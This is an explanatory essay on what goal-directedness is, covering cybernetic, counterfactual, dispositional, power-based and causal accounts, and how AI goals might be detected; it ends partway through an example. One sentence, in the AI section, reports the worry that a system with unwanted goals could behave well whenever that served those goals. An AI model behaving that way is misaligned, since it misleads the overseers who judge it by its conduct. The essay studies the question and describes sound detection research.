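# Goal-directedness as a counterfactual property, and whether its mechanism can always be found

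## What are goal-directed behaviour and the mechanism behind it?

Goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that tends towards some outcome and would adjust to keep tending towards it if circumstances changed. A hunting falcon and a homing missile are standard examples. Since the 1940s philosophers have tried to work out what such different things have in common, and whether it is something in what they do or in how they work inside.

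A thermostat is about the simplest case of goal-directed behaviour. Suppose two identical rooms each have an electric heater. In one room, a thermostat switches the heater on when the temperature falls to 18 degrees and off when it reaches 20. In the other, a timer switches the heater on at six in the morning and off at seven. The weather is steady, and both rooms happen to cool to 18 degrees at six and warm back up to 20 at seven. If someone logs the temperature and the state of the heater every minute for a week, the two logs will be the same.

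Then someone opens a window at noon. Both rooms cool down, and the thermostat's heater comes on, but the timer's heater stays off until six the next morning. Or someone brings in a fan heater at half past five, so both rooms are already warm at six. The thermostat leaves its heater off, but the timer turns its heater on anyway. Only the thermostat responds to temperature, and you couldn't tell this from the week's log.

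Opening the window is an *intervention*, which means setting one variable from outside and letting the rest of the system respond. It reveals a difference between the thermostat and the timer that existed before anyone touched the window. On the Tuesday of the quiet week, the thermostat's heater would have come on at noon if someone had opened the window, but the timer's heater would not have. A statement about what would have happened if something had been different is a *counterfactual*. Philosophers call a property *modal* when it concerns what could or would happen, beyond what actually happens. Goal-directedness seems to be a modal property.

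The literature relies mostly on two more terms. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, calls a system *plastic* with respect to an outcome if it can get there from different starting positions or by different routes. He calls it *persistent* if, within some range of disturbances, it makes compensating changes that keep it on course. A disturbance is anything that would have prevented the outcome had the system not compensated, so the definition of persistence is already counterfactual. The thermostat is persistent because it makes up for the open window. It is only weakly plastic, since it can start from 17 degrees or from 5 but has just one way of warming a room. A falcon is more plastic and more persistent than the thermostat. It can set off from anywhere in the field, and it changes its line of flight when the prey moves or an obstacle gets in the way.

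The Nature Institute's *Goal-Directed Activity in Life* includes an early list of such marks by the biologist E. S. Russell. Action stops when the goal is reached and usually continues until then. If one method fails, others replace it, and the end-state varies less than the means of reaching it. The timer lacks the first mark, because it keeps heating a room that is already warm.

### How purpose became a matter of cause and effect

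Teleology, the explanation of things by their purposes, had a poor reputation in science by the 1940s. It seemed to need a cause that comes after its effect, as if the mouse a falcon will catch were already pulling the falcon along. In *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) wanted to keep the idea of purpose without the backwards cause. Their essay became central to the founding of cybernetics, a new field that studied complex systems. The essay came out of war work in which, according to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, Wiener and Bigelow had been trying to build a device to predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it. The device was not a success, but it led Wiener to think of purpose as *negative feedback*.

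In negative feedback, the gap between the present state and the goal controls what the system does next. Thermostats and target-seeking torpedoes both work this way. Everything that steers the torpedo happens before it turns, so the future does not influence it.

Rosenblueth and colleagues did not count a clock as purposeful, even though somebody designed it for a purpose, because its movement is not heading for any final condition. (The timer on the second heater is a clock with a switch attached.) They classed a snake's strike at a frog as purposeful, although it is over too fast for any signal from the frog to correct it on the way. They also saw that feedback can fail when a machine overshoots its target and then overcorrects, so that it swings wider and wider and misses. They compared this to patients with disease of the cerebellum, a part of the brain involved in movement, whose hands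 shake more and more as they bring a glass of water to the mouth.

The philosophers Gerd Sommerhoff (1950), Richard Braithwaite (1953) and Ernest Nagel (1961) took the idea further. They wanted to describe purpose in purely causal terms, without "goal" or "in order to" in the final description. In his *Review of Ernest Nagel, Teleology Revisited*, the philosopher Patrick Suppes wrote that the important point is that the analysis needs neither these terms nor any specifically biological notions, so it can cover both organisms and machines.

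Nagel's version is the most exact, and Tugby sets it out step by step in *Teleology* (2024). It concerns a system S, a state G that S can be in, and the parts of S that make a causal difference to G, called A, B, C and so on. Each part can be in various states, and together these make up the state of S at a given moment. When S is in G, a change in one part is a "primary variation" if it would take S out of G if all the other parts stayed as they were. S is "directively organized" towards G if, whenever a primary variation occurs, the parts change so that S is later back in G, or at least on its way there. A further variable for the surroundings extends the definition to disturbances from outside.

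Mammalian blood fits the scheme well. In *Goal-directed systems and the good*, Bedau describes how its water content stays near 90 per cent. The kidneys remove water from the blood and the muscles release water into it. When the animal drinks or sweats, both rates change, and their combined effect pushes the concentration back towards 90 per cent. Nagel treated goal-directedness as a matter of degree because systems differ in the range of variations they can cope with. For example, a small heater can make up for the heat lost through an open window in October, but not through a missing wall in January.

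The definition includes systems that its supporters did not want to count as goal-directed. A marble at the bottom of a bowl rolls back when pushed in any direction, so it is plastic and persistent too. Nagel answered that the laws of nature alone link the push to the restoring force in the marble, while in a genuine case the link depends on how the system is built. His example was the Watt governor, a pair of spinning arms that regulates the speed of a steam engine. If the governor is disconnected from the engine, any engine speed can occur with any spread of the arms. Bedau replied that smashing the bowl breaks the marble's link in the same way. He examined five such repairs to the definition and found counterexamples to each, including a steel pendulum with a magnet underneath, which has two independent restoring forces but no goal.

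Tugby suggests in *Teleology* that we could accept the marble as goal-directed to a very low degree. It returns to the bottom after a push inside the bowl but after few other disturbances, and it will not return if you lift it out. This is probably the easiest answer, but Nagel himself worried that if nearly everything that settles into an equilibrium counts as goal-directed, we can no longer use the word to tell things apart.

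### Mechanisms, in one place or in many

The mechanism explains how the thermostat does what it does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mechanisms in Science* (2015) gives a minimal definition that many philosophers of science now accept: a mechanism for a phenomenon consists of parts whose activities and interactions are organised so as to be responsible for it. In the thermostat, a sensor changes with the temperature, a switch changes with the sensor, and the heater changes with the switch. The same parts laid side by side on a table would not form a mechanism, because they would lack this organisation.

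The mechanism, which is the causal structure in the box on the wall, is also different from anyone's model of it, such as the diagram in the manual. The box can work well even if the diagram is wrong or missing.

The thermostat's mechanism is *localised*. We can point to its sensor and switch, and cutting the wire between them stops the regulation. But the definition doesn't require this. A room could instead have no thermostat and 200 tiny heaters, each with its own metal strip that closes a contact below a certain temperature. The strips' thresholds are spread evenly between 15 and 23 degrees, so more heaters run as the room gets colder. Suppose it is 5 degrees outside and a hundred heaters keep the room at 19. If the outside temperature then falls by ten degrees, more strips close and the room settles at about 17, whereas it would have fallen to 9 if only the original hundred heaters had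 kept running.

So the room regulates its temperature, if a little loosely, but no single part is the thermostat. Removing any one strip lowers the room's temperature by a few hundredths of a degree at most, and someone who tested the strips one at a time might well conclude that none of them mattered. This is a *distributed* mechanism, in which many parts share the work and none does it alone. The blood-water system is a mild case, with two organs. Looking for a mechanism in one place is a sensible way to start, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, but investigators sometimes have to give up this rule of thumb.

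### Two views of what a goal is

To find out whether something has a goal, people can watch what it does or look at how it works. In 1943, Rosenblueth and colleagues distinguished a "functional" method, which studies an object's internal organisation, from a "behavioristic" one, which ignores that organisation. They chose to study behaviour, so they examined an object's output and how it relates to the input.

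The same split appears in current work on AI. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) examines both sides. On the *behavioural view*, goal-directedness is a pattern in what a system does. The paper's main example is a measure by MacDermott and colleagues, which counts a decision as directed at a goal to the extent that assuming the system is trying to achieve that goal predicts the decision well. A mouse that keeps turning towards the cheese scores high, and one that wanders at random scores low. On the *mechanistic view*, goal-directedness is a kind of internal organisation. The paper's example is work by Xu and Rivera, who trained classifiers to tell from a network's internal activity whether the network is goal-directed.

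Rajcic and Søgaard object to both. They point out that without the cheese, wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese, since no move is better than any other. They conclude that goal-directedness reflects only how well a formal model fits the system, and is not an objective measure. That seems too strong for the two heaters. People may well disagree about whether to call the thermostat's behaviour goal-directed, but which heater comes on when the window opens does not depend on the observer.

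The two views can conflict even for a thermostat. If the heating element burns out, the sensor and switch still work, but the room stays cold. Judged by its behaviour alone, the device no longer appears to be directed at any temperature. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) raise the same worry about AI, since a system that keeps failing may lack the ability rather than the goal. They also worry that a system with unwanted goals could behave well whenever doing so served those goals.

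Their own study therefore examines both behaviour and internal activity. They had a language model navigate small grid mazes towards a target square, then rotated the mazes, reflected them, or swapped the start and the target. None of these changes made a statistically significant difference to the model's performance, so it showed plasticity in the sense defined above. They also decoded rough information about the model's position and the target's location from its internal activity. Researchers disagree about whether goal-directed behaviour guarantees a particular internal structure.

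### Two claims, one of them with three meanings

These points lead to two claims that are easy to confuse. The first is that goal-directedness is counterfactual, meaning that it consists at least partly in what a system would do under other conditions, so intervention is the natural tool for detecting it. The second is that the mechanism behind goal-directed behaviour can always be found.

"Can be found" might mean three things. The weakest is that a mechanism *exists*, which is hard to deny for any physical system. The thermostat and the timer react differently to the same open window, so something about them must differ, and whatever makes the difference will meet the minimal definition of a mechanism. Some critics complain that this definition is nearly trivial. They have a point here, because knowing that a system has a mechanism in this sense gives little indication of whether anyone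 will ever understand it.

A stronger reading is that the mechanism is *accessible in principle*, meaning that some finite set of observations and interventions would reveal it, however much work they took. A mechanism can exist without being accessible in this sense. Two different mechanisms might produce the same results under every observation and intervention that anyone could make, so no evidence could tell them apart. Philosophers call this *underdetermination*.

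The strongest reading is that the mechanism is *accessible in practice*, with the tools, time and computing power that investigators actually have. In the room with 200 strips, testing every combination of strips, in place or removed, would take 2 to the power of 200 experiments. That number is finite, but it has 61 digits, so nobody could run that many experiments. In this room, 200 measurements are enough, one for each strip's threshold, because the strips affect one another only through the temperature of the room. When the parts interact in more complicated ways, such a shortcut is not guaranteed.

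A complete list of a system's parts doesn't explain how they work together either. A large language model typically has billions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Its engineers can print out every one, but Rajcic and Søgaard still describe the weights as unfathomable to the engineer.

So the claim about counterfactuals could be true even if the claim about finding mechanisms is false. As Tugby notes in *Teleology*, investigators can often test for plasticity and persistence while knowing little about a system's insides, and Nagel's definition doesn't specify what does the compensating. If somebody sealed the thermostat in concrete, with only its sensor exposed and a cable running to the heater, opening windows over a winter would still show that it regulates the temperature, but not whether it contains a metal strip or a microchip.

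Rosenblueth and colleagues were in a similar position with the human body. They took it as a physiological fact that a person who reaches for a glass of water is acting on a purpose, but admitted that experimental physiologists were largely unable to explain the mechanism. Their inability to explain it with the instruments of 1943 leaves open whether the mechanism was accessible in principle.

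## Why is goal-directedness said to concern what would happen?

The cybernetic definitions had trouble with failure, because most of them relied on plasticity and persistence that observers had already seen. Tugby, following the philosopher Lowell Nissen, calls them "trial and success" theories. But a lot of goal-directed behaviour never succeeds. A homing missile can follow a decoy and miss the aircraft. Scientists can spend years looking for an element that doesn't exist, in which case there is no route to the outcome, let alone several.

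The philosopher Israel Scheffler pointed out in 1963 that we could drop the requirement of success, but that this leads to a new difficulty. If a cat crouches in front of a mousehole and no mouse comes out, its crouching fits both the hypothesis that it was after a mouse and the hypothesis that it was after a bird. For someone watching the cat, this is ordinary underdetermination, a gap in what they know. But anyone who thinks that a goal is nothing more than a pattern in behaviour has to accept, as Tugby notes in *Teleology*, that there is no fact about what the cat was after. Tugby's own example is a baby who cries in the night while both parents sleep through it. Presumably the baby wanted something in particular, such as milk or a cuddle, even though nobody came.

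Nagel and his allies had ruled out explanations that appeal to desires, such as saying that the cat wants a mouse. They couldn't appeal to a designer's intentions either, because a weapon might home in on people its designer never meant to harm, as Rosenblueth and Wiener observed in 1950.

In 1976 Andrew Woodfield considered a repair on their behalf. No mouse appeared, but if one had, the cat would have pursued it. Tugby turns this into a definition, which comes to the following:

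*The cat's crouching is directed towards catching a mouse if and only if, had a mouse come out of the hole, the cat would have caught it, adjusting its movements as necessary.*

The main reason for saying that goal-directedness concerns what would happen is that the cat can then have a goal on an afternoon without mice. But "if and only if" makes the definition a strong claim. A cat that is after a mouse but would not have caught one refutes it, and so does a cat that would have caught one but is not after a mouse.

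### The live wire and the salmon

Philosophers have tried the same kind of definition on *dispositions*, which are properties like fragility and solubility. A glass can be fragile without ever breaking. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) describes Rudolf Carnap's early proposal that if you put something in water, it is soluble if and only if it dissolves. This doesn't settle whether a sugar lump that stays dry is soluble, much as the trial-and-success theories don't settle the case of a cat that never sees a mouse. Gilbert Ryle, Nelson Goodman and W. V. Quine turned to a counterfactual definition, on which a thing is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M if C came about. The definition of the cat's goal has the same form, and Tugby shows that it faces the same counterexamples.

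C. B. Martin published the best-known counterexample in 1994. Suppose a wire is live if and only if current would flow from it into any conductor that touched it. Now attach an "electro-fink", a device that cuts the power at the instant a conductor touches the wire. The wire is live until then, but no current would flow if you touched it. The device can also work the other way round, making a dead wire live whenever a conductor comes near, so that current would flow from a wire that is dead at the moment. Philosophers now call anything that interferes in this way a *fink*.

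Tugby imagines that the cat's owner would offer it salmon the moment the mouse appeared. The cat likes salmon better and would forget about the mouse. So it isn't true that the cat would have caught the mouse, and by the definition it was never after one. Nissen had found similar cases in 1981, well before Martin. In one, a person is trying to unlock a door but would give up if the lock looked intimidating. In another, a person wants to lift a heavy weight but would pull a muscle as soon as they tried.

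Adding "provided the cat's goal had not changed" would be an easy fix, but it would make the definition of having a goal circular. David Lewis proposed a better fix in 1997. He noticed that finks generally work by changing the internal property responsible for the disposition, so he required the object to keep that property long enough to respond. On his account, a glass is fragile if it has some internal property such that, if someone struck the glass and it kept the property long enough, the blow and the property would together make it break.

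Tugby adapts this to the cat by asking whether it would have caught a mouse if one had appeared and the cat had kept the relevant psychological and physical properties until the hunt was over. The owner's offer of salmon would change the cat's state of mind, and a pulled muscle would change its body, so we can ignore both cases. Tugby leaves open which properties the cat has to keep, and for how long. But the definition now refers to something inside the cat, so nobody could apply it with much confidence just by watching the cat. Nagel's allies probably wouldn't have minded, since they already assumed that some sort of mechanism produces the behaviour.

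### Boron rods, shadows and a bowl of cream

Lewis's repair doesn't help when the interference leaves the object's internal properties unchanged. Alexander Bird's 1998 example is a pile of uranium that, above a certain mass, is disposed to undergo a devastating chain reaction. Operators prevent this by inserting boron rods, which absorb the radiation. The uranium keeps all its internal properties but doesn't undergo the reaction, so Lewis's definition wrongly implies that it isn't disposed to. Bird called this kind of interference an *antidote*, after the drug that saves someone who has swallowed poison but leaves the poison just as poisonous.

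The matching case for goals comes from Douglas Ehring, who in 1984 described a bird of prey that keeps wounding its prey when it is trying to kill. Tugby suggests that the prey in that area might cast unusual shadows that disorientate the bird. The shadows don't change the bird's hunger or skill, but it would still fail to kill, so the definition implies that killing isn't its goal. If we replace "killing" with "wounding" in the definition, it even implies that wounding is the bird's goal.

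Replacing "would have caught" with "would have pursued" would make the definition circular, although it would cover the disorientated bird, which would still pursue its prey. Pursuing something means moving *in order to* catch it, which is the idea the definition is supposed to explain. We could describe the movement more neutrally, as closing the distance to the prey however it turns, but a cat also moves this way when it follows its kitten.

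Antidotes make the definition miss real goals, and *mimickers* make it count systems as having goals they lack. Lewis's example of a mimicker is a styrofoam dish, which is not fragile but makes a noise when struck. The noise infuriates a man called the Hater of Styrofoam, who comes over and tears the dish apart, so the dish would break if you struck it. Lewis's extra condition doesn't exclude this case, because the dish keeps the internal structure that makes the noise.

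Scheffler had already raised this problem in 1963 with the example of a cat crouching at a mousehole. The cat would also have gone for a bowl of cream if one had appeared, so substituting "cream" for "mouse" in the definition implies that the cat was crouching there in order to get cream.

The cream example seems more damaging than the finks and antidotes because it needs no strange devices or unlucky coincidences. Any animal likes more than one thing. But the cream counterfactual concerns what the cat would go for, whereas the question was what its *crouching* was for. A cat asleep by the fire would go for a mouse too, but it isn't sleeping in order to catch one. A more relevant question might be whether the cat would stay at the hole if it discovered that the hole was empty, although finks and antidotes could upset that answer just as easily.

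According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Sungho Choi and Lars Gundersen defend the simple definition against the counterexamples by denying that a glass wrapped in packing material is disposed to break when struck. They say it is disposed to break *when struck without the packing*, which is what the counterfactuals imply. By the same reasoning, our cat is directed only towards catching a mouse in the absence of salmon. The position is consistent, but it has the odd implication that two physically identical cats could have different goals because one has an owner standing behind the door with a piece of salmon.

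Lewis rejected this defence for finks because he thought an object's dispositions depend only on what it is like in itself. Yet he treated the wrapped glass much as Choi and Gundersen do, and the encyclopedia points out that his two positions are hard to reconcile.

### "Unless an obstacle intervenes"

In all of these cases something gets in the way, so we could just add the condition that nothing does. In Woodfield's own formulation, the behaviour would have reached its outcome if there had been no obstacles, and the absence of something essential, such as the mouse, counts as an obstacle too.

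This only helps if we know what an obstacle is. We can't list every obstacle, because there is no end to the things that might spoil a hunt. If we define an obstacle as anything that would prevent the outcome, then the definition means only that the cat would catch the mouse unless something stopped it. That is true of every cat, and also of a brick, so the definition doesn't distinguish things that are goal-directed from things that aren't.

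The two heaters in the previous section show the problem with the clause "unless something prevents it". The thermostat would keep the room at 20 degrees unless something prevented it, but so would the timer, if an open window counts as something that prevents it. The open window is how we told the two apart, so a definition that excludes all obstacles can't distinguish a system that persists despite them from one that doesn't.

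Appealing to "normal" or "ideal" conditions doesn't help much either, as Nick Kroll argues in *Teleological Dispositions* (2017). Suppose you swallow poison, take the antidote and survive. You might say that the poison would normally have killed you. If someone asks why, the natural answer is that it is disposed to kill. So you were using the disposition to decide what counts as normal, and you can't then use normal conditions to define the disposition. Interference is also common. Kroll quotes Michael Fara's example of people who are disposed to fall asleep when tired but can't because of street noise.

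Choi has suggested that ordinary conditions are the ones that people who use the concept regard as ordinary. This works fairly well for glasses. It is harder to apply to a predator that fails in most of its hunts, and a machine that nobody has seen before has no conditions that people regard as ordinary.

Manley and Wasserman (2008), in *On linking dispositions and conditionals*, count cases of interference instead of trying to exclude them, and hope that the other cases outweigh them. On their account, something is disposed to do M in circumstances C if and only if it would do M in a suitable proportion of the possible cases of C. Each case is a scenario that settles everything causally relevant to the result. Vetter, in *On Linking Dispositions and Which Conditionals?*, argues that each case must settle everything, not only what is causally relevant.

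To apply this to the cat, we consider all the ways a mouse might come out of the hole, in daylight or darkness, quickly or slowly, with an owner holding salmon or with nobody at home. The cat is after a mouse if it would catch one in enough of these cases. The salmon no longer matters much, because it appears in so few of them. The proposal also allows goal-directedness to come in degrees, as Nagel thought it did.

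Manley and Wasserman's account also deals with flukes. Kroll describes a concrete block that shatters only if a sledgehammer hits one particular spot with just the right force. Suppose that for two seconds, by chance, any blow would land on that spot. For those two seconds, the block is disposed to shatter under the simple definition. On Manley and Wasserman's account it isn't, because the block would survive in nearly all the possible cases.

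But it is hard to say what proportion is suitable. There are infinitely many possible cases on both sides, so we can't just count them. We need some way of weighting them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes finding one as a tremendous task. Kroll also offers the processor in his computer as a counterexample. It is disposed to overheat when it runs a large number of processes, but any engineers able to build it would know this and fit a fan, so in almost every possible case it stays cool. It is still disposed to overheat, which is why the fan is there. Ehring's bird would be in a similar position if its whole species hunted among confusing shadows. The proposal also doesn't solve the problem of the cream, because the cat would probably get the cream in a higher proportion of cases than it would catch the mouse, which can run away.

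People are still trying to analyze dispositions in terms of conditionals. Friend, in *Structural Equations and Analysis of Dispositions*, uses a type of formal causal model and argues that it can handle antidotes and mimickers. But according to *A causal Bayes net analysis of dispositions* (2021), no account based on conditionals yet handles all the counterexamples satisfactorily. Tugby thinks this record is bad enough to make it worth trying something else, though he doesn't claim to have proved that goal-directedness can't be defined in terms of counterfactuals.

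### Goals as powers

The definition may reverse the order of explanation. In *Teleology*, Tugby compares the problem to one in Plato's *Euthyphro*, where Socrates asks whether the gods love what is pious because it is pious, or whether it is pious because they love it. Does the cat have its goal because it would chase a mouse, or would it chase a mouse because it has that goal? The second sounds more natural. It also explains something the definition leaves unexplained. When nothing is happening at the mousehole, something about the cat must make it true that it would pounce if a mouse appeared, and on the second view that something is its goal.

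Tugby answers that goal-directedness is a *power*. Realists about powers hold that dispositions are genuine properties of things, and that each is directed towards some result whether or not the result ever occurs. Salt in a dry cellar, for example, has the power to dissolve. For Tugby, goal-directedness is a power that some complex systems have, and it differs from other powers in being plastic and persistent. This power explains the counterfactuals and is not made up of them, so finks and antidotes cause no difficulty. The bird among the shadows has the power to kill its prey, but the shadows stop it from exercising that power. On this view goal-directedness is still a modal property, since a power is always a power for something that could happen, but we can't define it by a list of counterfactuals.

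Kroll explains how some counterfactuals would follow from a power. When something activates a disposition, either the result comes at once or a process begins that would end in the result if nothing interrupted it. This may look like the useless clause about obstacles again, but Kroll replies that "interrupted" has a definite meaning when a process is directed at an end, because there is a point at which the process is complete. A hunt is complete when the cat has the mouse, so the salmon interrupts it. The solution is neat, but it is only available to someone willing to treat direction towards an end as a basic fact, and Nagel hoped to explain that direction.

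In Molière's play *The Imaginary Invalid*, a student doctor explains that opium sends people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". It would be about as helpful to say that a thermostat keeps the room warm because it has a power directed towards warm rooms. Alexander Bird makes a more technical version of this point in a review of *Teleology*. He argues that whatever a power can explain about the actual world, we can explain equally well by an ordinary property together with a law of nature. For the thermostat, these are the composition of the metal strip and the laws of thermal expansion. That seems right, so the counterexamples show only that a certain kind of definition fails, not that direction towards an end is one of the basic ingredients of the world. Similarly, we can explain why glass breaks even though nobody has a perfect definition of "fragile".

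Bird also asks us to imagine a thermostat whose printed dial has slipped, so that it heats the room to 18 degrees when the pointer is at 20. A second thermostat, with a correct dial, is set to 18. The two have the same powers and do the same thing, but in Bird's view the first is failing to achieve its goal and the second is succeeding. If so, a system's powers don't settle its goal. But we can avoid this conclusion by separating the device's goal from the user's. Both thermostats are directed towards 18 degrees, while the person who turned the first dial wanted 20.

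Impossible goals are more of a problem. Ehring describes a man called Smith who is trying to accelerate a spaceship beyond the speed of light, which nothing has the power to do. So if being directed towards an outcome means having a power to bring it about, Smith's behaviour isn't directed towards going faster than light, although he is obviously trying. In *Teleology*, Tugby considers Carrie Jenkins and Daniel Nolan's suggestion that some powers are for things that can't happen. A car might have the power to move in a certain way on a frictionless surface, although the laws of physics allow no such surface. Tugby supports this with a form of Platonism, the view that properties exist whether or not anything ever has them. Smith's behaviour can then be directed towards the property of travelling faster than light, even though nothing will ever have it.

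Explaining the spaceship case this way takes a lot of metaphysics, and the explanation still doesn't cover every case. A mathematician may spend ten years trying to prove a conjecture that is false. The outcome is impossible in the strictest sense, and Tugby finds it difficult to see how there could be a corresponding property. He allows that cases like this might involve a separate kind of goal-directedness that doesn't depend on a power, but then the theory would no longer be general.

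The definition in terms of success also fails for Smith, since he would not have succeeded under any circumstances. But many other counterfactuals are true of him. If the engine failed, he would repair it, and if someone offered him a better fuel, he would try it. Facts like these convince us he is trying.

### Selection and mistakes

Some philosophers look to the past instead. Barandiaran and Rama explain in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* that the selection-history theory defines a trait's function by the effects that mattered when natural selection favoured it. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but they spread because they pump, so pumping is their function. The same could apply to the cat. Its ancestors crouched at holes, caught small animals and left more kittens, and none of them found cream there. Crouching at holes would then be for catching small animals,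 even in a cat that never catches one. This theory handles both the failure and the cream, which none of the counterfactual definitions does. It also explains how a trait can malfunction. In *Function and Teleology*, Garson mentions the diseased kidney, which doctors describe as malfunctioning because its function is to extract waste from the blood.

But selection works over many generations, so it is a poor guide to what a particular cat is doing at a particular time. This cat may have learned that its owner hides treats in the hole. The selection-history theory also has trouble with systems that have no history. If a perfect copy of a thermostat formed by accident, it would have no goal according to the theory, even though it would switch on the heater if you opened a window. Bird would presumably accept that, because he thinks such an object isn't a thermostat until somebody uses it as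 one. Nagel's followers would say that it is goal-directed from the start. Capraru sees several other difficulties with the theory and proposes to solve them by adding a clause about contributing to goals, but then we need an independent account of what a goal is.

Barandiaran and Rama prefer to look at what keeps the organism alive now. A heart's function is to pump because the rest of the body currently depends on its pumping. In their account of goal-directed behaviour, an animal begins an action in relation to a goal, compensates for disturbances or changes strategy along the way, and stops when it succeeds or has reason to give up. They ground all this in how living things maintain themselves. A thermostat does nothing to maintain itself, so it wouldn't count as goal-directed on their account.

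Hill, Oderberg and colleagues (2025), in *Mistakes in action*, start from the fact that goal-directed activity can go wrong. It has to happen when it is needed and only then, starting and stopping at the right moment. Their main example is blood clotting. Clots prevent dangerous blood loss after an injury, but the platelets that start a clot cannot detect an injury as such. They react to a *marker* for it, a short, repeated sequence of three amino acids in collagen, a protein that comes into contact with the blood when a vessel tears. Fatty deposits in an artery can expose the same sequence when there is no wound. The platelets then respond as they always do, and may mistakenly start a clot that blocks the artery.

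Markers are useful because the real target is often too complicated or too slow to respond to directly. Food takes hours to reach the tissues that need it, so an animal that kept eating until they were nourished would eat far too much. Animals stop eating in response to earlier signals, such as a stretched stomach. Markers also make deception possible. Flies land on the Venus flytrap because it smells like food.

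In a shorter essay, Oderberg, Hill and colleagues, in *To Err Is (Not Only) Human*, distinguish mistakes from mere failures. An animal that gets hit on the head by a rock has suffered a failure, but one that tries to eat a rock has made a mistake. Another of their examples is a cat that jumps on a shrew, taking it for a mouse, and then spits it out. This is helpful for Scheffler's problem, because the spitting out is better evidence of what the cat was after than the jump. (It wouldn't spit out the cream, unfortunately.)

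If a mistake is something that fails to serve the goal, we have to know the goal before we can identify a mistake. That would ruin a definition of the kind Nagel wanted, but Hill and colleagues aren't offering one. They want to describe goal-directed behaviour clearly before anybody explains it, and they warn against building a particular mechanism into the description. Birds, for example, might build nests by following a few simple rules, or they might need memory and learning. Biologists have to find out which, so the description shouldn't assume either.

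Their account is still full of counterfactuals. If clotting has to happen when a vessel tears and not otherwise, then a healthy clotting system is one that *would* respond to a tear, even when no vessel is torn. They also say that you find out what a part contributes by altering or removing it and seeing whether the outcome changes.

### Evidence without a definition

Tugby concludes in *Teleology* that counterfactuals may well be evidence for goal-directedness, even though goal-directedness doesn't consist in them. Similarly, a fever is evidence of an infection but isn't the infection itself, since some infections cause no fever and some fevers have other causes. Doctors still find it useful to take a patient's temperature, but they also ask about aspirin, because it can lower a fever while the infection remains.

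Investigators can treat the counterexamples in the same way. If they suspect that the salmon is distracting the cat, they can send the owner out of the room and wait for another mouse. They can watch the bird hunt in a different light, or calculate what the uranium would do without the boron rods. In each case, some further fact makes one counterfactual misleading, and more interventions can usually reveal that fact. So although no single counterfactual defines a goal, a large and varied set of them can be very good evidence for one. Manley and Wasserman's "suitable proportion of possible cases" is too vague for a definition, but it is useful here too, because an experimenter can report that a cat caught the mouse in 17 of 20 trials and list the conditions.

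This only works if having a different goal would change what the system does. The selection-history theory allows for exceptions, because no experiment on the accidental thermostat could distinguish it from a factory-made one.

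## Why test for goals by intervening, and what can interventions not settle?

Counterfactuals are hard to use as evidence because nobody can observe something that didn't happen. The usual solution is to make it happen. To find out what the thermostat would do if someone opened a window, you open one. The experiment and the counterfactual are still different things, though they are easy to confuse because this method works so well. Causal theory lets us state fairly exactly where they differ.

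In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution* (2018), the computer scientist Judea Pearl sorts causal questions into three levels. At the level of *association*, you only watch. For example, a shop can learn from its receipts that customers who buy toothpaste are more likely to buy floss. At the level of *intervention*, you change something. Old receipts are a poor guide to what will happen if the shop doubles the price of toothpaste, because past price rises may have come at times when customers were behaving differently anyway. At the level of *counterfactuals*, you ask how past events would have gone if something had been different. If you took an aspirin and your headache stopped, you might ask whether it would have stopped without the aspirin.

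Each level has its own notation. P(y | x) is the probability of y when you see x, and P(y | do(x)) is the probability of y when you set x yourself. The counterfactual P(yₓ | x′, y′) is the probability that y would have occurred if x had occurred, given that x′ and y′ actually occurred. Pearl's main claim is that answering a question at one level requires information from that level or a higher one.

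### What opening a window adds

In a *structural causal model*, each variable has an equation that sets its value from its causes and unobserved background factors. You intervene on a variable by replacing its equation with a fixed value. The heater's equation uses the temperature in the thermostat room and the time of day in the timer room, but both equations gave the same results in the quiet week. Opening the window at noon replaces the window's equation and leaves the heater's unchanged. P(heater comes on | do(window open)) is then 1 in the thermostat room and 0 in the timer room.

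A longer log of quiet weeks wouldn't have helped. *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) proves that observations never determine the results of every intervention unless you assume something about the causes. A natural cold snap at noon might be as useful as opening a window, but only if you assume that the cold affected the heater through the thermostat, and not through a caretaker who switches it on by hand on cold days.

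Observation can even suggest the opposite of a cause's true effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2021) describes an imaginary drug. Of the patients who take it, 74 per cent survive, compared with 32 per cent of those who don't. Yet if doctors gave it to everybody, only 25 per cent would survive, compared with 40 per cent if they gave it to nobody. The drug harms most people but helps those who are naturally resistant, and doctors mostly prescribe it for a symptom that only resistant patients have.

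In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward proposes, roughly, that X causes Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. A barometer falls before a storm, but pushing the needle down by hand doesn't bring a storm, so the barometer isn't a cause of it. The intervention has to affect Y only through X, and it can't be correlated with any other cause of Y. If you knock the thermostat's dial while climbing up to the window, you won't learn much from what the heater does next. On Woodward's account, the temperature is a cause of the heater coming on in only one of the two rooms.

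### Systems that adapt when their actions work differently

Many things respond to interventions without having goals. A puddle gets bigger if you pour water into it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes a narrower test. It defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would change its policy (its rule for choosing actions) if its actions had different effects on the world. A firm that sets its price to maximise profit fits this definition, because it would choose another price if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe does not fit, because it would not grow if the pipe were wider. A definition that considered only what the rock actually does might count it as an agent, since it blocks the water completely.

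To state the test precisely, Kenton and colleagues need a way to represent changes in how the world works. They give every ordinary variable a partner called a *mechanism variable*, which fixes how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. ("Mechanism" here means only this rule of dependence, not a set of organised parts.)

Their simplest example has a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. The mouse chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go with probability p = 0.75 and otherwise slips the other way. The cheese is on the right with probability q = 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The three ordinary variables are the mouse's choice, its position, and whether it gets the cheese. The mechanism variables are the mouse's decision rule, the slipperiness p, and the cheese placement q.

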